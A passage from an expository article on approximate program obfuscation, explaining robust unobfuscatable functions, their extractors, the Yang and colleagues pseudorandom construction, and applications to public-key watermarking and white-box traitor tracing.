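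An obfuscator with a random error rate of 1% therefore cannot be secure if its users may obfuscate the same program repeatedly. This does not settle whether it can be secure when the attacker holds only one obfuscated copy, which is the case that VBB security for one program concerns. Barak and colleagues treat security for several programs as a separate, stronger requirement, and their theorem does not cover a single copy with an error rate well above 1/p(k).

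### Errors that always fall on the same inputs

The theorem also does not cover fixed errors, however few. The extractor needs the copy to be right on α. If random errors are rare on every input, the copy is usually right on α, but an obfuscator with fixed errors can produce a copy that is always wrong there.

The obfuscator can even remove some of the secrets from the program. It replaces the C part and the third part with circuits that always output zeros, and it makes D's comparison with β always fail. The C part and the third part each change on only one of their 2^k inputs. The comparison changes only when k submitted ciphertexts decrypt to β, which is a 1/2^k fraction of its inputs. The new program therefore agrees with the original on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. But it contains no information about β or the random string γ that the third part used to output, so no algorithm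 can recover them from it, even with unlimited time. An impossibility proof for fixed errors therefore needs different functions.

Barak and colleagues acknowledged that a program with fixed errors would be good enough for some applications of obfuscation, but not all. They left this case as an open problem, and Bitansky and Paneth later found the functions needed to solve it.

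## Can an obfuscator escape by being wrong on a fixed share of inputs?

An obfuscator that may err on a fixed share of inputs can escape the impossibility proof for the 2001 functions, because their secrets appear only at inputs so rare that it can leave the secrets out. Making β appear more often would not repair the proof. If C output β on 1% of its inputs, anyone with oracle access would see it after about a hundred random queries, so β would no longer be a secret that the code could leak.

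A function that can't be obfuscated even when the obfuscator may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs must meet two conditions that seem to conflict. Its secret must affect nearly every output, because otherwise an obfuscator could remove the secret and make few errors. But the outputs that someone could collect through queries must not reveal the secret. The functions of Bitansky and Paneth meet both conditions.

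### Robust unobfuscatable functions

A robust unobfuscatable function family contains one function f_k for each key k and has two properties:

- Secrecy: if k is random, no efficient algorithm with oracle access to f_k can find k, except with negligible probability.
- Robust extraction: an efficient extractor computes k from the code of any circuit P′ for which Pr[P′(x) = f_k(x)] ≥ 1/2 + ε over a uniformly random input x.

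Here ε can be any noticeable quantity, such as 1% or 1/k². The extractor must work on every circuit that reaches this agreement, including one whose maker knew the extractor and placed the errors where they would interfere with it most.

Bitansky and Paneth have two theorems, which differ in what the copy may do and in what they assume:

1. If trapdoor permutations exist, there is a family whose key leaks from any copy that agrees with the original on slightly more than half of all inputs.
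2. If one-way functions exist, there is a family whose key leaks from any copy that never gives a wrong answer, even if it refuses to answer with probability close to 1.

The first theorem reaches the natural limit of one half. Bitansky and Paneth later published a journal version of it in *On Non-Black-Box Simulation and the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation* (2015).

### Spreading the hidden point over all inputs

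Yang and colleagues, who later built a related family, describe Bitansky and Paneth's functions as random-self-reducible versions of the 2001 functions. These versions replace a query on the hidden point α with two queries on inputs that look random.

The functions of Yang and colleagues show the idea in its simplest form. Let F be a PRF with a secret key, and replace C with two parts:

- A(x) = F(x)
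- B(x) = F(x XOR α) XOR β

Someone who knows α can pick any x, evaluate A at x and B at x XOR α, and combine the results:

A(x) XOR B(x XOR α) = F(x) XOR F(x XOR α XOR α) XOR β = β.

With four-bit strings, suppose α = 0110 and x = 1011. Then x XOR α = 1101, and B(1101) = F(1011) XOR β. Since A(1011) = F(1011), XORing the two outputs gives β. This works for every x, so an obfuscator can't hide β by getting a single input wrong. If x is uniformly random, so is x XOR α. A copy that is wrong on 5% of A's inputs and 5% of B's inputs therefore still yields β for at least 90% of all x.

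Someone with oracle access who does not know α sees only values of F at unrelated points, which look like independent random strings. To learn anything about β, she would have to query A on one input and B on another whose XOR is α. With k = 128 and a billion queries, she can form at most 2.5 · 10^17 pairs of inputs, one to A and one to B, and the chance that any of them has XOR α is below one in 10^21.

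All of B's outputs depend on β, so an obfuscator can no longer remove β without changing B nearly everywhere. It could still drop B entirely if B's inputs made up only a small share of the total. To prevent this, each input of the combined function contains one input for every part, and each output contains all the parts' answers. A copy that drops B is then wrong on nearly every input. This construction also makes functions with different keys differ almost everywhere, as extraction near 51% agreement requires.

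### The extractor, for a copy that only refuses

The extractor does not know α, so it has to work with encryptions of α's bits, as in the 2001 construction. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key, would make this easy but requires stronger assumptions. According to Yang and colleagues, Bitansky and Paneth's functions instead carry out the operations on the encrypted bits, as D did in 2001.

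A simplified function with these ingredients has five parts. It uses the PRF encryption scheme, and F now takes a second input c, a list of k ciphertexts. Dec(c) is the k-bit string they encrypt, and s is the secret the extractor tries to recover, such as the rest of the key.

- E(r) returns encryptions of all k bits of α, with coins that depend on r.
- A(x, c) = F(x, c).
- B(x, c) = F(x XOR α, c) XOR β.
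- The gate part takes two encrypted bits, the name of an operation (AND or XOR) and a random string, and returns a fresh encryption of the result.
- T(x, c) = F(x XOR Dec(c) XOR β, c) XOR s.

An obfuscator could make the comparison with β fail every time, so T replaces that comparison. Since s affects all of T's outputs, the obfuscator has no special inputs where it could make the output wrong.

Suppose first that the copy never gives a wrong answer but refuses on 5% of inputs. The extractor proceeds as follows:

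1. It submits random strings r to E until it gets an answer, which gives it the encrypted bits of α. In 2001 it had to request each bit by its position, and an obfuscator could block those k inputs at no cost.
2. It picks random x and c and obtains A(x, c), which equals F(x, c).
3. It turns the encryption of α into an encryption of x XOR α. This takes no query. A ciphertext for a bit b consists of a random string and a masked copy of b, so flipping the masked bit flips b.
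4. It runs the copy's B part gate by gate on the encrypted x XOR α. The result is an encryption of F(x, c) XOR β. It knows F(x, c) from step 2 and flips the corresponding bits, which leaves an encryption of β.
5. It picks a random string γ and flips bits again to get a list c* of ciphertexts for β XOR γ. For a random y, it queries T(y, c*). The two copies of β cancel inside F, so the answer is F(y XOR γ, c*) XOR s. It then queries A(y XOR γ, c*) and XORs the two answers to obtain s.

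The random γ makes c* look like a list of encryptions of random bits. Without it, every query to T in step 5 would contain an encryption of β, and an obfuscator could make the copy fail on exactly those queries.

Apart from the gates, steps 2, 4 and 5 depend on four values of the copy at random inputs. Each is missing with probability at most 5%, so at least 80% of attempts get all four. In step 4 the extractor runs the copy on a hidden input and cannot detect whether the copy refused. It detects a refusal only at the end, when the candidate key fails to reproduce the copy's answers, and then starts again with a new x.

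The secrecy of α depends on F's second input, c. If F ignored c, someone with oracle access could recover α one bit at a time. To find the first bit, she would use gate queries to prepare two lists of ciphertexts, one encrypting α₁00…0 (the first bit of α followed by zeros) and the other encrypting all zeros. She would then submit both lists to T with the same x. The answers would be equal if α₁ = 0 and different if α₁ = 1. Because F depends on c, two different lists give unrelated answers even when they encrypt the same string.

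### Getting through the gates

An obfuscator can still target the gate queries. A random gate query is equally likely to be any of eight cases (two operations and four combinations of hidden bits). A copy that gives no answer to one gate query in eight could therefore fail on every AND of two 1s. A run that needs such a gate would stop there, however often the extractor repeats the query.

The extractor can avoid this by hiding the bits from the copy. To compute the AND of two encrypted bits a and b, it picks random bits m and n, flips the ciphertexts accordingly, and asks for the AND of a XOR m and b XOR n. The result it wants follows from the identity

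a·b = (a XOR m)·(b XOR n) XOR n·a XOR m·b XOR m·n.

The extractor knows m and n, so after the AND query it needs at most two encrypted XORs and a flip. For example, if a = b = 1, m = 1 and n = 0, the query asks for 0 AND 1, which gives 0. The remaining terms are 0, 1 and 0, and the XOR of all four is 1, which equals a AND b. The XOR queries can use the same kind of random flips. If the copy refuses a query, the extractor draws new values of m and n, and it eventually reaches a case that the copy answers.

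The copy might also refuse every query that contains a particular ciphertext. The extractor therefore collects several encryptions of each bit and switches to another when the copy refuses one. As long as the copy refuses only a small share of queries, most of the ciphertexts remain usable.

This simplified function is not enough for much higher refusal rates. If the copy answers on fewer than half of the inputs, an obfuscator can choose those inputs so that the copy never answers at both x and x XOR α. For example, when the first bit of α is 1, the copy can refuse all inputs that begin with 1, because exactly one of x and x XOR α begins with 1.

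Using more hidden shifts solves this part of the problem. Let each output contain F(x XOR α_i) XOR β_i for 200 secret strings α_i, and suppose the copy answers on 1% of inputs. For a random x, the copy answers on an average of two of the 200 inputs x XOR α_i. At least one x in 199 must therefore have two or more answers, since otherwise the average could not reach two. Each of these answers contains F(x) XOR β_i for its own i, so the extractor can XOR two of them to cancel F(x) and obtain β_i XOR β_j, which can replace β. The gates raise a similar difficulty, because a copy that rarely answers can return only ciphertexts that it won't accept later. The second theorem of Bitansky and Paneth still covers copies that fail to answer with probability close to 1, and it assumes only one-way functions.

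### Why wrong answers need a check

The extractor can retry when the obfuscated program refuses a query, but it can't tell from an answer alone whether that answer is wrong. If 1% of gate queries get a wrong answer, a run of a million gates will almost certainly contain errors.

The extractor cannot correct errors by taking a majority vote directly, because it cannot see the encrypted values. Ten encryptions of the same bit look like ten unrelated strings, so it cannot tell which of them encrypts the wrong value. It could compute the majority under encryption, but that requires more gates, which can also be wrong. The extractor therefore needs a way to recognise a wrong answer when it receives one.

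The functions of Bitansky and Paneth contain a verification key for this purpose. Yang and colleagues explain that the extractor needs this key and that the function has to include it in every output. A key that appeared only at certain inputs could be removed as easily as β was from C. When every output includes the key, the extractor can recover it by majority vote from any copy that is right on more than half of the inputs.

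The extractor finds the genuine verification key by running the copy on many random inputs and taking the key that appears most often. If the copy agrees with the original on 51% of inputs, at least 51% of its outputs contain the genuine key, so false keys appear in at most 49%. With 100,000 random inputs, the chance that the genuine key fails to get a majority is below 1 in 400 million.

The vote is also the reason for the limit of one half. A hybrid of two functions would have one verification key in half of its outputs and a second key in the other half, so the vote would be a tie. If agreement falls to 10%, the genuine key can be one of up to ten that appear equally often, and an extractor that tried them all would produce a list of candidate functions.

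An ordinary digital signature on each answer would not be a sufficient check, because the function would have to contain the signing key. The obfuscator receives the function's source code, so it could use that key to sign wrong answers. The check must therefore reject wrong answers even from someone who knows every secret in the program, without helping someone with only oracle access learn any of those secrets.

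A non-interactive zero-knowledge proof does both. It is a string that anyone can check to confirm that a statement is true, without learning why it is true. The verification key contains a commitment to k, which fixes k without disclosing it, and a long random string used to make and check the proofs. Each output consists of the value f_k(x), the verification key, and a proof that the value is correct for the committed k. If the random string is long enough, almost certainly no false statement has a valid proof, so knowing the secrets does not help the obfuscator produce one.

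With such proofs, the extractor can build a new program that runs the copy, checks the proof against the verification key chosen by the vote, and outputs ⊥ if the check fails. The new program never gives a wrong answer, and if the copy agreed with the original on 51% of inputs, it outputs ⊥ on at most 49%. That is well within the range of the second theorem, so an extractor that handles ⊥ outputs can finish the extraction.

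The outputs of these functions do not look random, because each one contains the same verification key.

### What the trapdoor permutation is for

If a copy's only errors are refusals to answer, its answers need no checking, and one-way functions are enough. Proofs of correctness need a stronger assumption. Uriel Feige, Dror Lapidot and Adi Shamir showed in 1990 how to build non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs from trapdoor permutations, using both the trapdoor and the fact that the function is a permutation.

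The random string in the verification key consists of blocks y₁, y₂, and so on. With the trapdoor, the prover can invert the permutation π on each block to find the string x_i with π(x_i) = y_i. A suitable bit computed from x_i looks random to everyone else. To disclose that bit, the prover publishes x_i, and anyone can check it by computing π(x_i). Because π is a permutation, only one string maps to y_i, so the prover cannot disclose a different bit. The prover thus has a list of hidden random bits that it did not choose and cannot change, but can disclose one at a time. Feige, Lapidot and Shamir turn such a list into a proof of any statement whose truth is easy to check with the right evidence. In a robust unobfuscatable function, the function is the prover, and the evidence is k together with the randomness of the commitment.

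RSA is the best-known candidate for a trapdoor permutation. A toy version cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8. Raising the result to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder undoes this, since 8⁷ is 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2. The exponent 7 is the trapdoor, and it is easy to compute from 3 and 11, the factors of 33. If 33 is replaced by a number with hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to find the trapdoor on an ordinary computer without knowing the factors.

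The theorem does not depend on RSA, however. Canetti and colleagues point out that the construction works with any trapdoor permutation, so the theorem assumes only that one exists. Breaking RSA keys of a certain length would not refute this assumption, which concerns how the difficulty grows as keys get longer. A fast factoring algorithm would rule out RSA, but the theorem would still hold if another trapdoor permutation existed. Cryptographers can also build a trapdoor permutation from one-way functions and a sufficiently strong form of iO, so anyone who expects iO of that strength to be possible has little reason to doubt the assumption.

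If no trapdoor permutations existed, the first theorem would not rule out obfuscators that are wrong on a fixed share of inputs, but that would not prove that approximate obfuscation is possible. As long as one-way functions exist, the second theorem would still rule out obfuscators whose programs err only by refusing to answer.

### From average agreement to a leak

An approximate obfuscator's output has to agree with the original program only on average, and the extractor recovers nothing from the least accurate obfuscated programs. A short calculation shows why enough accurate ones remain, and gives a share roughly twice the ε/2 that Canetti and colleagues guarantee.

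Let a be the agreement of one obfuscated program with the original, and suppose that the average of a over the obfuscator's coin tosses is at least 1/2 + ε. Let p be the probability that a program has agreement of at least 1/2 + ε/2. These better programs have agreement of at most 1, and all others stay below 1/2 + ε/2, so

1/2 + ε ≤ p · 1 + (1 − p) · (1/2 + ε/2).

Solving for p gives p ≥ ε/(1 − ε). Each of the better programs is right more than half the time by a noticeable margin, so the entire key can be recovered from it.

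VBB security allows the attacker only one output bit, so she must turn the key into a yes-or-no answer. Answering with the first bit of the extracted key may not work, because the obfuscator could make its program lead to a key with the opposite first bit as often as to the real key. Her answers would then be right only half the time.

She can prevent this by choosing a random subset of the key bits beforehand and answering with their XOR. If the extractor returns the real key, her answer is right. If it returns any other string, her answer is right for exactly half of all subsets, and the obfuscator has no access to her choice. Averaged over the subsets, she is right with probability at least p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2, apart from the extractor's small chance of failure, so at least one fixed subset does at least this well. The key is completely hidden from a simulator with oracle access,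 so the simulator cannot do noticeably better than 1/2.

| Average agreement | Agreement of the better programs | Minimum share of such programs | Attacker's chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | at least 62.5% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 60% | at least 55% | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| 52% | at least 51% | 2.04% | 51.02% |
| 50.1% | at least 50.05% | 0.10% | 50.05% |

VBB security tolerates only a negligible advantage, so a constant advantage of 0.05 percentage points is too large. The extractor needs more random inputs as the agreement approaches one half. At 50.05%, it needs about 40 million to find the verification key with the same confidence that 100,000 provide at 51%. If ε were as small as 1/2^k, the number of inputs would be exponential and the share of better programs would be negligible, which is why the theorem requires ε to be noticeable.

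The same argument settles a case that Barak and colleagues left open, in which the attacker has a single copy from an obfuscator with a random error of 1%. On average, such an obfuscator's programs agree with the original on at least 99% of inputs. At most one program in 49 can be wrong on 49% of inputs or more, so at least 97.9% of the programs agree with the original on more than 51% of inputs. When the original is a robust unobfuscatable function, the attacker can recover the key from any one of those programs. This result requires the stronger assumption that trapdoor permutations exist.

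## Can a function whose outputs look random also leak from an inaccurate copy?

Any copy of a Bitansky and Paneth function that is right on slightly more than half of the inputs leaks the function's key. But every output of such a function contains the same verification key, so two queries are enough to tell the outputs from random strings. Many cryptographic programs, including the simple encryption scheme built from a pseudorandom function (PRF), need outputs that look random. So an obfuscator that only had to handle PRFs, and could be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, might still have been possible.

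Barak and colleagues had already constructed unobfuscatable PRFs by using pseudorandom values where their functions would otherwise output zeros. Those PRFs leak from exact copies and from copies with very rare random errors. But an obfuscator with fixed errors can leave β out of its copies of these PRFs, as it can with the other functions they constructed in 2001.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues constructed the first PRF that leaks despite fixed errors, which they call a robust unobfuscatable PRF. It contains a secret s, which can be any message of the right length, and it has two properties:

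- Pseudorandomness: no efficient algorithm with oracle access can tell the function from a random one, even if that algorithm chose s.
- Robust extraction: an efficient extractor computes s from the code of any copy that is wrong on at most a share δ of the inputs, even if the copy's maker knew the function's entire key.

One version uses fully homomorphic encryption and allows δ to be almost one sixth. The other needs only one-way functions, but δ has to be negligible.

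### Four branches

The PRF uses the same hidden shifts as the earlier robust functions, but it cannot combine its parts in the same way. A function that takes a separate input for each part and returns all the answers together does not look random, because two queries that share the input for one part would get the same answer from that part. This would almost never happen with a random function.

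In the version with fully homomorphic encryption, each input therefore begins with an index that selects one of four branches. The rest of the input is a string x and a list c of ciphertexts. With F for an ordinary PRF and Dec(c) for the string that c encrypts, the branches are:

- E(x, c) = an encryption of α, with coins that a second PRF computes from the input
- A(x, c) = F(x, c)
- B(x, c) = F(x XOR α, c) XOR β
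- T(x, c) = F(x XOR Dec(c) XOR β, c) XOR s

A, B and T work as in the simplified robust function, but there is no branch for evaluating gates. Homomorphic encryption lets the extractor run a circuit on encrypted bits by itself, so it needs only a handful of answers from the copy. If the copy is wrong on a negligible share of inputs, three steps are enough:

1. The extractor gets an encryption of α from E.
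2. It queries A(x, c) for random x and c, runs the copy's B branch under encryption on x XOR α, and XORs the two results to get an encryption of β.
3. It picks random strings γ and y and turns the encryption of β into a fresh list c* that encrypts β XOR γ. In T(y, c*), β cancels inside F, so XORing the answer with A(y XOR γ, c*) leaves s.

For example, let β = 1010, γ = 0110 and y = 0011. The list c* encrypts β XOR γ = 1100, and T evaluates F at 0011 XOR 1100 XOR 1010 = 0101. The extractor doesn't know β, but it can get the same string by computing y XOR γ = 0011 XOR 0110 = 0101.

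### Ciphertexts that the key holder cannot recognise

The obfuscator knows the decryption key, and with an ordinary homomorphic scheme it could use this key to stop the extractor. Genuine ciphertexts can be a tiny share of all strings of their length, and the obfuscator can use the key to recognize them. It could then make the copy answer wrongly whenever c consists of genuine ciphertexts. The copy would be wrong on only a negligible share of inputs, but these would include every list c* that the extractor submits.

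To prevent this, Yang and colleagues modify a scheme that Craig Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters published in 2013. Decrypting one of its ciphertexts gives a number between 0 and q − 1, which is close to 0 if the encrypted bit is 0 and close to q/2 if the bit is 1. Decrypting a random string can give any number in that range. With q = 1,000, a key holder who kept getting numbers like 3 and 498 would know that the ciphertexts were genuine.

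Before submitting a ciphertext to T, the extractor adds a random number between 0 and about q/2. An encryption of 0 then decrypts to a random number in the lower half of the range, and an encryption of 1 to a random number in the upper half. Because of γ, the encrypted bits are random, so the numbers are spread evenly over the whole range, as they would be for random strings. T can still read each bit by checking which half the number is in. Adding the random number makes further computation on the ciphertext impossible, but the extractor no longer needs to compute on it.

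The public key causes another difficulty, because the extractor needs material from it to compute on ciphertexts and can get that material only from the function's outputs. Material that looked the same in every output would make the function recognisable, as the verification key did. Each ciphertext therefore carries its own randomised version of the material.

The extractor adds encryptions of zero to a ciphertext to make it look fresh. An obfuscator could skew these encryptions, for instance by never returning one that begins with 000. So each ciphertext contains many encryptions of zero, and the extractor adds up a random selection of them.

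### A vote on the secret

If the copy is wrong on a constant share of inputs, such as 10%, a single run may give the wrong s. The extractor cannot check the intermediate results, because the function has no verification key. It also cannot take a vote on them, because different encryptions of the same α look unrelated. The first value it can compare across runs is s itself.

It therefore repeats every step N times. It collects N encryptions of α, uses each of them to make N encryptions of β, and uses each of those to compute N values of s. Then it takes three rounds of votes:

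1. For each encryption of β, it keeps the most common of the N values of s.
2. For each encryption of α, it keeps the most common of the N values that survived the previous round.
3. It outputs the most common of the last N values.

A single vote over all N³ values might fail. Suppose the copy is wrong on 40% of A's inputs. The extractor uses A once to find β and once to find s, so a run gets both right with probability only 0.6 · 0.6 = 36%. In the nested vote, each round needs a majority only for its own step. If an encryption of β is genuine, each value computed from it has a 60% chance of being right, and with N = 1,000 the chance that the right value fails to get a majority is below 1 in 400 million. The other 40% of the encryptions of β may lead to wrong values, but the right values outvote them in the next round.

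### From one eighth to one sixth

Each branch covers a quarter of the inputs. An obfuscator that may be wrong on a share δ of all inputs can put all its errors on one branch, where they are four times as dense. The extractor needs more than half of its attempts at each step to succeed, so it is safe if

4δ < 1/2, that is, δ < 1/8.

Spreading the errors over two branches doesn't help the obfuscator. When the extractor looks for β, it pairs each input of A with one input of B, so each wrong answer spoils only one pair. If the copy errs on a fraction a of A's inputs and a fraction b of B's, at most a fraction a + b of the pairs fail, and a + b cannot exceed 4δ. The same holds for the pairs of A and T that reveal s.

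At δ = 10%, at most 40% of the attempts at any step fail, so the right value wins every vote. At δ = 13%, the obfuscator can XOR the same string t into 52% of T's answers. The extractor then computes s XOR t more often than s, so it outputs the wrong secret.

No other extractor could reliably do better at 13% error. A function with the same keys but the secret s XOR t disagrees with the corrupted copy on the other 48% of T's inputs, which is 12% of all inputs. The copy is therefore acceptable for both functions, and its code need not reveal which one the obfuscator started from.

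Yang and colleagues raise the limit by removing the E branch and adding an encryption of α to every output. Unlike the verification key in the earlier robust functions, this encryption is fresh each time and looks random. Each of the three remaining branches covers a third of the inputs, so the error rate on any one branch is at most three times the overall rate δ. The condition becomes 3δ < 1/2, or δ < 1/6. An error rate of 13% then spoils at most 39% of the attempts at a step, and 16% at most 48%. At 17%, the obfuscator can corrupt 51% of T's answers, which again makes the majority vote wrong.

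The extractor needs a great many attempts when the error rate is close to the limit. Yang and colleagues set N = λ/ε² for an error rate of 1/6 − ε, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128 and ε = 1%, N is 1.28 million, and the extractor computes about 2 · 10^18 values of s. The extractor is efficient only in the theoretical sense that this number grows polynomially.

One sixth is also the exact limit for this function. Two versions that differ only in s give different outputs on a third of the inputs, and a copy can match each version on half of that third, which gives it an error rate of one sixth for both. Tolerating a higher error rate would require a function in which s affects more of the outputs. This is not ruled out in principle, since ambiguity becomes unavoidable for every function only at an error rate of one half.

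### What someone with oracle access sees

The values of F at different inputs look like independent random strings, and XORing β or s into them does not change this. The outputs of A, B and T can therefore look non-random only if two queries evaluate F at the same input. For A and B, the two queries must have the same c and strings x that differ by α. For A and T, the strings must differ by Dec(c) XOR β, which someone with oracle access cannot arrange without β or an encryption related to it.

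A repeat requires at least two queries. Until one occurs, all the answers look random and contain no usable information about α, β or the decryption key, so the next query has only a negligible chance of producing a repeat. The encryptions of α also look random, because the scheme has pseudorandom ciphertexts. They are of little help without B's code, which is needed to run B under encryption and get from an encrypted α to β.

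An algorithm with enough time to read the whole table of outputs could find α, because A(x, c) XOR B(x XOR α, c) equals β for every x and c. In *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications*, Branco, Döttling and colleagues show that some functions cannot be obfuscated in a strong sense even though they look random to an algorithm that can read the whole table. This strong sense requires that obfuscated programs for two random keys look alike.

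The counterexample uses witness encryption, which lets anyone with a solution to a stated puzzle decrypt a message. The puzzle here is to find a short program that computes most of the function's table. A random table has no such program, so the ciphertext looks random to someone who has only the table, and the function can include it among its own outputs. But an obfuscated program for the function is a solution, so anyone who has one can decrypt the ciphertext. The example is contrived, and it doesn't work with a copy that has errors in the part of the table the puzzle covers, because that copy doesn't solve the puzzle as stated.

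### With one-way functions alone

The construction from one-way functions adds branches that compute on encrypted bits for the extractor, as D did in 2001. Its three-bit index has eight values. Three select A, B and T, and three others select branches that return encryptions of α, evaluate a gate, or re-encrypt a bit. The last two select branches that return pseudorandom strings, included only to fill up the index.

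The extractor now has to run the whole B branch gate by gate, and any gate query can return a wrong answer. Gate queries use one of eight index values. An obfuscator can concentrate its errors on these queries, and on one of the four combinations of two hidden bits, which makes errors up to 32 times as dense there as among all inputs. With a million gates and δ = 10^−9, the probability that wrong answers to gate queries make a run fail is at most 3.2%. With δ = 10^−6, the same bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

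Nested votes do not solve this problem. The extractor cannot compare encrypted results after each gate, so it would have to carry every candidate through to the end, and the number of candidates would grow by a factor of N at each gate. With 10 candidates per gate and 100 gates, there would be 10^100 combinations. The extractor for the homomorphic version needs only three levels, however large the copy is. Because of this growth in combinations, Yang and colleagues guarantee extraction from the one-way-function version only if errors affect a negligible share of inputs, which is still more error than the PRFs of 2001 can withstand.

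| Functions | Assumption | Do the outputs look random? | Fixed errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRFs of Barak and colleagues | One-way functions | Yes | None |
| Bitansky and Paneth | Trapdoor permutations | No | Just under 1/2 |
| Yang and colleagues, with gate queries | One-way functions | Yes | A negligible share |
| Yang and colleagues, with homomorphic encryption | Circular security of a lattice-based scheme | Yes | Just under 1/6 |

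Circular security means that an encryption scheme stays secure when its owner publishes an encryption of the secret key. Cryptographers generally believe the scheme of Gentry, Sahai and Waters has this property, but they have not proved it from the standard assumption about lattices. Yang and colleagues leave open whether their watermarking schemes can tolerate changes to a constant share of inputs without assuming circular security. As of December 2026, no later work appears to have answered this question or raised the limit of one sixth.

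### Carrying a watermark

Yang and colleagues developed these PRFs to watermark software. A watermark cannot protect a function that an attacker can learn completely from queries, because the attacker could then write a new, unmarked program for it. Watermarking research has therefore concentrated on PRFs.

Earlier watermarking schemes for PRFs relied on a secret key whose holder could remove any mark. A public-key scheme has no such key, and anyone can mark a program or check it for a mark.

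The simplest marking method in their work uses a puncturable PRF. The owner of such a PRF can make a weakened key that gives the right output everywhere except at one input x* and does not reveal the right output y* there. The marked program contains this weakened key. Checking a program requires a hint consisting of x* and f(y*), where f is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. The checker runs the program on x*, applies f to the result, and considers the program marked if this value differs from f(y*). An attacker could remove the mark only by finding y*, and neither the weakened key nor the hint makes this feasible.

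But someone who finds an unknown program does not know which hint belongs to it. The program must therefore contain the hint in a form that the attacker's changes cannot remove and the outputs do not reveal. A robust unobfuscatable PRF can hold the hint this way, as its secret s. The watermarked program appends the outputs of this PRF to its own. The checker runs the extractor on the PRF half of the program to obtain the hint, then uses it to test the other half for the mark.

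The attacker cannot remove the mark from the half that contains the weakened key, however many outputs she changes, so the scheme tolerates as many changes as the PRF that carries the hint. It tolerates changes on a negligible share of inputs under standard lattice assumptions, and on almost one sixth if the homomorphic scheme is also circularly secure. The schemes that tolerate almost one half need a secret key, so their users must trust whoever holds it. The puncturing method shows only whether a program is marked. To embed a longer message with the same tolerance, Yang and colleagues need iO as well.

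The marked program is still a PRF to anyone who can only query it, and the checker needs the program's code to find the mark. In earlier schemes with public checking, the checker finds the mark through queries, so anyone else with oracle access can find it too and tell the outputs from random ones.

Later work has extended the marking method rather than the PRF that carries the hint. *Public-Key Watermarkable PRFs with Dynamic Bounded Collusion* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses attackers who compare several marked copies of a program. Earlier schemes fixed the maximum number of such copies at the start, while this one allows the limit to change. It keeps the framework of Yang and colleagues for turning a scheme with hints into one without them.

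A checker with a secret key can work with much less accurate copies. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025) uses one-way functions to construct watermarks that can be recovered even from a program that is correct on only a small share of random inputs. If the program gets the whole output right with probability 5%, the checker recovers the mark with probability at least about 5%. This does not improve on the one-sixth figure for unobfuscatable PRFs, because their extractor gets only the copy's code.

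### Tracing leaked decryption keys

For decryption programs, an extractor can succeed with far less accurate copies and without a secret key. Zhandry obtained this result in *White Box Traitor Tracing* (2021) while working on a privacy problem. In a traitor tracing scheme, each user gets a personal decryption key containing identifying information. If a user leaks a decoder, a tracer can identify whose key it contains. In most schemes, the tracer only sends ciphertexts to the decoder and observes the answers.

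If anyone can trace this way, anyone can also trace honest users from a distance. In Zhandry's example, a group of dissidents chats in encrypted messages. Government agents could post specially prepared ciphertexts, watch who reacts, and extract the members' identities from their keys. Zhandry proves that no scheme with public tracing through queries alone can prevent this.

His solution is to put an unobfuscatable function g into each key, with the user's identity as its secret. Each key also has a random tag. A special ciphertext can contain a tag and an input x for g, and the key with that tag decrypts it only if g(x) = 1. The tracer proceeds as follows:

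1. It finds the tag by a binary search, using ciphertexts that only keys with tags above a certain value can decrypt.
2. It writes a program that computes g(x) for any x by sending special ciphertexts to the decoder and observing how often it decrypts them.
3. It runs the extractor for g on the code of this program and obtains the identity.

A government agent with only remote access can query g as well, but queries to an unobfuscatable function do not reveal its secret.

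The decoder may be very unreliable, as long as it distinguishes encryptions of two messages noticeably better than guessing. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on ciphertexts that its key can decrypt and 50% on all others. After 2,000 special ciphertexts for the same x, the tracer can tell these two rates apart with an error probability below 1 in 20,000. The decoder cannot selectively do worse on certain values of x, because the encryption hides x.

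The tracer's program is therefore an almost exact copy of g, even though the decoder is a poor copy of the original decryption program. The tracer's program may still be wrong on some inputs, but only on ones that the decoder's maker could not have found efficiently. Zhandry shows that the functions of Barak and colleagues also leak their secret from a copy with errors of this kind, so g does not have to be robust. The complete scheme needs public-key encryption and non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs. Its ciphertexts grow with the number of users who may pool their keys, whereas with iO they stay the same size however many users there are.

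The same approach might produce a more tolerant PRF, but it would need a public-key watermarking scheme for PRFs in place of traitor tracing. No such scheme existed until Yang and colleagues built one from a robust unobfuscatable PRF, so they could not use this approach themselves.

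## For which functions do errors make obfuscation possible?

Cryptographers designed the functions described so far to leak information through any copy, exact or inaccurate. Many simpler functions are easy to obfuscate if errors are allowed, because the obfuscator can publish a program that contains only what anyone could learn through queries.

### Publishing what a learner finds

Barak and colleagues point out that any class of functions can be obfuscated, even under the strongest definitions, if an efficient algorithm can learn it exactly from queries. For example, a program may compute the XOR of a secret selection of its n input bits. Someone with oracle access can submit the n inputs that contain a single 1. The answer is 1 exactly when that bit belongs to the selection, so these n queries determine the function. An obfuscator can make the same queries and publish a new program written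 from the answers.

Wee (2005), in *On obfuscating point functions*, proved that if the attacker may output more than one bit, a function can be obfuscated if and only if it is efficiently and exactly learnable. The attacker can output the obfuscated program itself, so the simulator has to produce a working program from queries, which makes it a learner.

The same method works with errors. Suppose an efficient learner L with oracle access to P outputs a program h that agrees with P on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs, except with probability δ. The obfuscator runs L, uses P to answer its queries, and publishes h. For any attacker A, the simulator proceeds as follows:

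1. It runs L and passes L's queries on to the oracle.
2. It gives the resulting program h to A and outputs A's answer.

The attacker receives h with the same distribution in both cases, so

Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] = Pr[S^P(|P|) = 1].

The simulator's output has exactly the same distribution as the attacker's, although VBB security permits a negligible difference. The argument needs no unproved assumption, and the same simulator works for every attacker, including one who outputs long strings or has side information about P. The published program has fixed errors, which average at most ε + δ.

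A partial converse also holds. Under the definition that Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam (2007) propose in *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes*, a family of deterministic functions has an obfuscator only if the family is approximately learnable.

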